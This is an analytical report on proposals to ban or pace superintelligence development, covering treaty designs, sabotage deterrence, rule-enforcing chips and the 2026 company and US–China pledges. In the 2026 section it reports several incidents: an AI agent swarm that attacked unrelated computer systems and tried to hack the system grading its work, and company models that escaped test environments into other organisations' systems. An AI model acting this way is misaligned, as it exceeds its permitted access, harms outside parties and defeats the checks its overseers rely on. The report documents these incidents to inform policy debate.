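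This design would be decentralised only between the United States and China, which would form a coalition with nobody above it. For other countries, such as Brazil or Britain, the two acting together would be much like a single controller, since no third country could resist both. The nuclear record suggests that dominant powers can restrain countries that depend on them, but there is very little precedent for two dominant powers enforcing a ban on each other.

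If China blocked the inspection of a suspected training run on its territory, the United States could still attack the site on its own authority. The council is supposed to review such an attack, but the United States could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. The council is therefore useless in the most important case, and the outcome depends on what each country will risk against a nuclear-armed rival. The same is true if the United States cheats.

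The treaty would still leave the two better placed than they are now. Each would have inspectors in the other's facilities and a register of its chips, and a sudden refusal to admit the inspectors would be a warning. Scher and colleagues point out that chips in a few known places are also easier to disable. Unfortunately, that helps an aggressor too, because a cheater with one hidden data center could attack its rival's declared ones and leave the rival unable to catch up.

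The draft also leaves countries able to break out quickly, because the chips still work. Scher and colleagues think that if members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version so that people could keep using today's AI.

### Countries that stay outside

MIRI argues that a ban could work even if some countries refused to join, provided the coalition included those that make advanced chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make such chips, and the ones they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also monitor their own data centers so that outsiders could not rent computing power for forbidden work.

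Citizens of member countries would be barred from funding, teaching or carrying out banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Member countries would get access to the coalition's supervised computing, while countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services.

This argument is good for chips but weaker for algorithms. MIRI accepts that an outsider with few chips could keep improving its algorithms until it needed fewer, although it expects this to take many years. Outsiders could also create problems for the treaty without coming close to superintelligence. Members would have to spend money monitoring them, and a member could hide its own forbidden research on their territory. If an outsider seemed about to build superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the treaty and join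 the race themselves.

The argument also assumes that both superpowers have joined. A separate proposal would start without either, relying on middle powers, countries with some economic weight but little chance of winning an AI race. Its treaty would take effect once members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would just about qualify. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries that refused inspection. Penalties would increase in fixed steps as a country crossed more dangerous thresholds, ending in complete economic isolation and, in extreme cases, a claimed right of self-defence. All members would act at the same time, making it harder for the target to single one out for retaliation.

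A middle power has reason to join because doing nothing is also risky. If it relies on a superpower, it is betting that its ally will win the race, keep control of the AI and then respect the independence of a country it no longer needs. As the coalition grew, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining first, which might eventually lead them to cooperate instead of racing.

The coalition's leverage would depend heavily on its members. The Netherlands and South Korea matter far more to the chip supply than their share of world output suggests, but both rely on the United States for their defence. Washington could offer each member a separate deal to leave. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* adds that old alliances and distrust of Beijing pull Western countries towards Silicon Valley first, so a coalition meant to restrain both superpowers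 might end up restraining only China.

Nicholas Miller found that nuclear sanctions mainly deter countries that depend on the sanctioner and have not yet started a weapons program. This is discouraging for the middle-power plan, because the punishers depend on the countries they want to punish, and those countries started developing AI long ago. A superpower that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous economic losses to get it. Supporters of the plan propose heavy penalties for leaving and the more extreme measures in response, but they concede that the plan needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger.

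### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed an arrangement that does not strictly need a treaty. They think a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed about to gain a permanent lead, and that the expectation of sabotage can deter both from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with hidden interference in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks, then missiles. To keep the conflict under control, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

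Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. This is the right kind of threat if the winner of the race can no longer be punished, but it works only if rivals notice the project in time.

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help, which he thinks would produce a superintelligence in months. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line leaves almost no margin for error. Companies also automate their research gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. For example, whether the recursive self-improvement that Amodei describes crosses Hendrycks's line depends on how much the human researchers still do, which a foreign government would struggle to measure.

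AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. It might also watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek surprised American officials with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Better spying would help, but spies who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, which gives the rival a reason to keep them out. A false alarm in Green and Porter's model starts a price war between companies, but here it could start an actual war, and a government that expects to be attacked by mistake has a reason to strike first.

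Sabotage might also fail. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. A company can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI reports that in war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed development. A delay may not deter a government that hopes to dominate the world, so the attacker would have to threaten a wider conflict beyond the project itself.

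The plan is also somewhat circular. Its supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence slows the race without a fight only if the leaders on both sides already accept its logic. It adds that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

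*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) assumes that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and proposes measures to make those threats more stable. That assumption seems right, though limited, since Scher and colleagues include much the same threat in their treaty.

With its critics' improvements, MAIM would look a lot like the American and Chinese half of the draft treaty, in which each country watches the other and attacks as a last resort. MIRI would move the red line back to chip factories and large data centers, which outsiders can see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements to track all AI chips and perhaps to forbid data centers in bunkers or on submarines. But MAIM would still let both countries continue AI development up to a line that neither can see clearly, whereas the treaty has them stop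 well short of the danger.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Punishment for defectors can also be built into the hardware. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to other countries what the chip has been doing and block forbidden computations.

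These two abilities lead to different agreements. In a reporting agreement, the chips supply evidence and governments respond to violations. In an enforcing agreement, the chips apply a set of rules that no country can change alone. A small group of major powers would all have to sign each new version, and a version might expire after three months so that everyone had to install the next one. If the powers could not agree, a majority could extend the old rules, so that no single power could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Countries that distrusted each other's engineers could each supply a processor and have the chip lock itself whenever the processors gave different results.

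To compare the agreements, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one of them cheats, the other notices sooner or later and the race restarts. Let *W* be the value of winning that race, *p* the probability that it ends in a catastrophe for both, and *s* the probability that the first cheater wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as zero, and so does catastrophe. Neither rival gains by cheating as long as

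*W* × (1 − *p*) × *s* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. The table gives the limit for other beliefs.

| Value of winning | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | No limit |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | No limit |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 40% |

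Two equal rivals that restart the race at the same moment each have a 50 percent chance of winning. The whole bottom row is below 50 percent, so even instant detection could not save an agreement between leaders who thought winning was worth five times as much as peace, unless they put the chance of catastrophe above 60 percent. In the other rows, detection can make the difference. Once *p* is above 1 − 1/*W*, no head start is worth having. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

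The same calculation shows which countries would sign. With a value of 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, so it would want a concession before it joined. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20 percent, it would expect only 0.96 and would join on equal terms.

The model is slightly too favorable to agreements because it assigns no value to losing to a human rival, which most governments would prefer to dying with everyone else. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the 74 percent limit would fall to about 68 percent. Mutual racing is also stable in this game, so two rivals who would both prefer the agreement may never reach it if each expects the other to cheat.

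Reporting and enforcing agreements differ mostly in how much of a lead the first cheater gets. Under a reporting agreement, chips are not locked, so the victim can restart its own work as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps *s* close to 50 percent. Under an enforcing agreement, a cheater that has secretly found a way around the lock can do banned work while everyone else's chips stay locked. It might even prolong its advantage by refusing to sign new rules that would unlock them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a reporting agreement would probably be more stable if detection is fast.

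Chips that enforce the rules are safer than chips that only send reports if even a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage before anyone responded. If reports arrived almost continuously, a cheater might have to do this within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not consider very plausible in 2025. It would become more plausible if better algorithms allowed dangerous training runs to finish that quickly.

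The two agreements would also fail differently. If a reporting agreement collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start using them for forbidden work very quickly. The resulting race might be faster and more reckless than the one the agreement had stopped, although fear of such a race gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement. An enforcing agreement might fail for only one country. A single software flaw could unlock all of that country's chips at once, and its rivals might feel they had to attack before it was too late.

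Chips that enforce the rules would do part of a single controller's job, because they would stop a violation without waiting for a vote, but no government could rewrite the rules alone. They could also support a milder kind of deterrence. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large data centers. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar veto and call it a less explosive variant of MAIM. A country might be more willing to press a switch than to launch a missile, which makes the threat more credible. But an aggressor could use the switch too, and it wouldn't affect hidden stocks of older chips.

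### What leaders expect cheating to bring

All these designs become much easier to enforce if leaders think that a country that cheated successfully would lose control of its AI, because cheating would then gain it nothing. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that world leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it. The page concedes that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and says that the world should be ready to use force against such a government.

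Its example of restraint is North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons because that would be suicide. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of nearly every other country. Building a superintelligence would itself be the fatal step, so the example is reassuring only if leaders see the experiment as suicidal.

Many experts are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming that AI outperforms humans at everything. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong. A leader with such beliefs would be near the left side of the table, where an agreement can hold if winning is worth only a little more than peace and detection is quick. Inspection matters most for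 leaders like this, because it would hardly be needed if every leader expected to die and would not be enough if every leader expected an easy victory.

Which country is ahead also affects which is likely to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose between racing and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear a loss of control enough, and both race if neither does. In some cases between these extremes, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A coalition might therefore expect cheating from whichever power is behind. At present that is probably China, but a ban that stopped the leader's progress could reverse the order.

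Roussel and colleagues think the range of conditions under which a moratorium would be stable is still narrow but may be widening, because experts and the public are becoming more worried. They cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe. Such polls may influence a government that has to win elections, but they are weak evidence of what officials in Washington or Beijing would approve in secret.

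A government also cannot see what its rival believes. A leader who privately expects to win has good reason to talk about the danger, since a frightened rival might stop. Accepting inspectors is more convincing than a speech because a cheater would lose something by doing it. Joint research on the risks could also help, as joint measurements did in the argument over Soviet nuclear tests.

### Objections to the ban itself

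The investor Peter Thiel has argued in interviews that controlling dangerous AI would take a world government that watches every computer, and he regards that government as a greater threat than the AI. The designs above partly support his view, because most of them ultimately rely on a rival's willingness to attack if a superpower cheats. But a treaty that tracks large groups of chips would require much less surveillance than watching every computer.

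The ban might eventually have to cover home computers. According to MIRI, an H100 is about three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so 16 of them equal roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a single home computer could do the work of that cluster in about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that it would be wrong to try. They want to ban research partly so that the ban never has to extend that far. But the research ban also requires surveillance, since governments would have to keep track of the people who know how to do the research.

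Others object to stopping at all. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a pause by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed to the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The objection about China would not apply to a joint ban that China complied with. The objections about innovation and bureaucracy still would, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities, the American lead and a good deal of money.

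They also admit that a government could abuse the treaty's powers to track researchers and control computing. They argue that the present course is worse, because if somebody did manage to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. That argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now for protection against a distant danger. Aarne and Petrie would limit the abuse by putting enforcement only in specialised AI chips and perhaps by building in a minimum amount of computing that no later rule could take away, though they think this would be hard to engineer.

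The two governments in charge could also abuse the research ban to keep every other country behind them, much as the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, but the United States and China would both have to agree that this had happened, so either could keep the ban in force after the danger had passed. A third country that disagreed would have to give up its large groups of chips to leave.

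## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

No government has adopted any of these designs. By December 2026 there were a few promises, most from American companies, and Washington and Beijing had begun to talk. Some of the promises concern the pace of development and others only commit companies to be careful, but none bans an experiment.

### From August to December

The pledges followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. METR published an investigation on 26 August.

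Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but by 2026 he expected that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

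ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported on 16 September that two of his rivals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had also said in recent days that AI development needed to slow down. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. President Trump objected to the idea of a slowdown.

That month Trump also hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, and the White House announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Trump has told federal agencies to do.

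Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reported that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

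Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, with an outline for legislation and Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days. Three days later, the companies that had signed the Accord accepted their first deadlines.

| Commitment | What the parties promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | Ongoing access to staff, systems and training | The evaluators | A bad report |
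| White House Accord | Four layers of safety controls | The company's own team, an auditor it hires, and its board | No set penalty |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | To talk, and to report incidents | Each government, for itself | None announced |
| Shenzhen talks | Unspecified guardrails and human control | Nobody named | None announced |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A delay before a new model helps to build others | Possibly the evaluators | No set penalty |

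Some binding rules do exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for these companies. The law does not limit how fast they develop AI.

### What the Accord asks of companies

The Accord is a promise to maintain safety controls and does not limit the size or pace of AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor what its models can do during training and use, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and should keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should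 oversee everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

The part about breaking in came after Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The Accord had no deadlines for two months, until the companies accepted some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company must have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline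 for external auditor*. There is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its pledges, and Semafor said they added "heft" to the agreement, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But a company could meet every December deadline without changing how it trains a model. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that the Accord sets no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

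The government's role is still unsettled. A White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February, to work out how the government should respond to rapid AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk, including the control of AI models. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and wants more data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

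### What embedded evaluators can and cannot see

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation such as METR but is based at the AI company, with an office, an access badge and a company laptop. Amodei bases the idea on banking supervisors, who may work at a bank alongside its staff. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic had started working with some embedded evaluators by the time of Amodei's second essay.

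An evaluator with real access could provide far better evidence than satellites or chip registers. They could read training code, learn about failed experiments, question engineers informally, and find out how much of the research the AI is doing by itself. They could also record when a model finished training and when it started work on its successor, the two dates needed to check a 14-day wait.

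How much an evaluator could learn depends on what "employee-like access" means, because employees of a secretive company often know little about other teams' work. An evaluator would also struggle to notice a project that managers kept off the company's ordinary systems, and would see nothing of a rival's laboratory or a secret government one. As AI does more of the research, the records may become too long for a small team to read without AI.

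The comparison with banks also overstates the evaluators' power. Bank supervisors answer to a government that can fine a bank or shut it down. METR can write a report, but a company that disliked it could end the arrangement. Expelling the evaluators would at least be a public warning, like a country's refusal to admit inspectors. The auditors under the Accord may be in an even weaker position, since each company hires its own auditor, who will presumably want to keep the contract.

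In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei therefore asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Until governments do, any company can refuse evaluators, including the companies that most need watching.

### The ladder of international agreements

Amodei ranked the agreements that the United States might reach with China and other rivals from easiest to hardest. He thought the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. The United States and China would lose little by agreeing, since neither wants strangers to have such weapons and both have already promised not to have them.

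Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The governments would have to agree on which results are too dangerous, and the tests themselves are sensitive because a test of how well a model can hack also measures how useful it would be as a weapon.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to enforce. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make everyone much safer. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. The comparison helps explain why countries might agree to a limit, but it is less helpful on how to verify one, because missiles are much easier to count than improvements in algorithms.

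The strictest option is a full pause, which Amodei considers infeasible. A pause is harder to keep than a speed limit, partly because a country gains more by secretly breaking it. Suppose, as a rough example, that AI research without limits would make three years of ordinary progress in a year, and a speed limit holds it to two. A country that secretly ignored the limit for six months would get half a year of ordinary progress ahead of one that kept it. Under a full pause, the same cheating would put it a year and a half ahead. The speed limit is therefore less tempting to break, but it is harder to check, because inspectors have to work out how fast research is going and can't treat all of it as a violation.

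Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips, and he describes pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Chinese state media have questioned the motives behind the proposal. Amodei's own position gives Chinese officials reasons to be suspicious, since a speed limit that applied equally to both countries would tend to preserve that lead. The model by Roussel and colleagues also suggests that the country that is behind often has more reason to cheat.

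So far the two governments have agreed on the lowest step of the ladder at most. The incident channel could still be useful before any treaty exists. If American analysts saw something alarming in a Chinese data center, they could ask about it before anyone took drastic action, much as an accused sugar refiner could explain itself at the Institute's weekly meeting.

### How the pledges compare with a cartel

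The Accord has only six members, slightly fewer than the average cartel that Levenstein and Suslow studied, which makes it look promising as a cartel. The auditors could one day do the job that auditors did for the makers of insulated pipe, but those companies had agreed on quotas, so an auditor could show who had exceeded one. The AI companies have not agreed on any common limit. Altman and Musk endorsed a slowdown in general terms, and Anthropic's 14 days bind only Anthropic.

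If the companies agreed on a limit, they would have a very strong financial incentive to break it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a public share sale, set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Companies that need this much money may be unable to be as patient as the cartel formula requires. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That removes some of the pressure, but private investors also expect growth.

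The members also have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to the others and to many of their competitors, so slower development could cost it sales without giving it the benefit of a safer product. No company has promised to act if another breaks its pledge.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, and neither did any Chinese company. In early December the Chinese company Alibaba released an open version of its Qwen 4 model that people can run at home, according to the technology site Paktechstan. Foreign sugar slowly took customers from the Sugar Institute, and companies outside the Accord could similarly take customers from American AI companies that held back for long, unless governments limited the outsiders as well.

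Amodei thinks competition can also favour safety. In his second essay, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This "race to the top", as he calls it, punishes careless companies without a central authority, because they lose talented staff. It probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt, like publishing a risk report, than for giving up months of progress. Anthropic is also not a neutral judge of how well its own strategy has worked.

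### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law is very strict with competitors who agree to produce less. If five AI companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer, and the companies could save a lot of money on computing. A prosecutor might see little difference between this agreement and a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support.

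Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The two men may be talking about different things. A company can hire auditors or delay its own model without permission, and companies can usually share safety research, but they run a legal risk when they promise one another to slow development.

People who want an exemption can argue that the law discourages the most useful kind of cooperation. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it risks prosecution if it arranges for everyone to slow down together. Without a legal way to make such an agreement, each company can truthfully say that it would slow down if the others did.

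There are good reasons, though, to be wary when competitors say that an agreement between them serves the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of using an agreement to share research on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting this. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected this defence.

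Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has objected that the slowdown proposals would concentrate power. The worry is reasonable, although smaller companies have an obvious commercial interest in raising it. If the current leaders write the limits, they could choose limits that they can tolerate but a newcomer cannot. They would also meet regularly to discuss their plans, and many cartels began with meetings of this kind.

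A law could avoid much of this problem. If Congress limited the pace of AI development, companies would be obeying the law and would not need to make promises to one another. Regulators could consult smaller companies before setting the limit and punish anyone who broke it. The government would then be the single controller within the United States, and the problem of enforcing limits through a coalition would remain only between countries.

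### Self-policing and its critics

Dave Karpf, an American scholar of politics and technology, is among the critics of letting AI companies regulate themselves. These critics gained some support on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team that finds problems is of limited use if its managers can ignore it. The Accord's board committee is supposed to prevent this by having the team report to directors who don't run the project, but those directors may not be willing to stop a model worth billions of dollars.

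Trump's adviser David Sacks defended the Accord as evidence that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". In his November essay, he goes further than the Accord and warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. Many Democratic leaders want AI legislation, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill.

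### Has development slowed?

The main sign of a slowdown is a training delay at Anthropic, which Amodei revealed in his second essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is more than a promise, because the company gave up some time. But it does not show that the whole industry is moving more slowly, and Anthropic's rivals could use the time to catch up.

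The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how often new models are ready. If each model helps to build the next and a new one is ready every 120 days, the wait stretches the cycle to 134 days. That slows progress by about 10 percent, or less if the company keeps working with its older model during the wait. Häggström had something close to this case in mind when he judged 14 days far too short. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by up to 32 percent. However fast development became, the wait would limit the company to about 26 generations a year. The wait therefore has little effect today but would have more in the runaway case that worries Amodei most, assuming that Anthropic kept to it when it had the most to lose by waiting.

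Other signs suggest that AI development has not slowed. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to let AI work more independently for longer. At the December meeting, officials and companies said that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography that protects data, a reassurance that would usually be unnecessary if the technology had slowed down.
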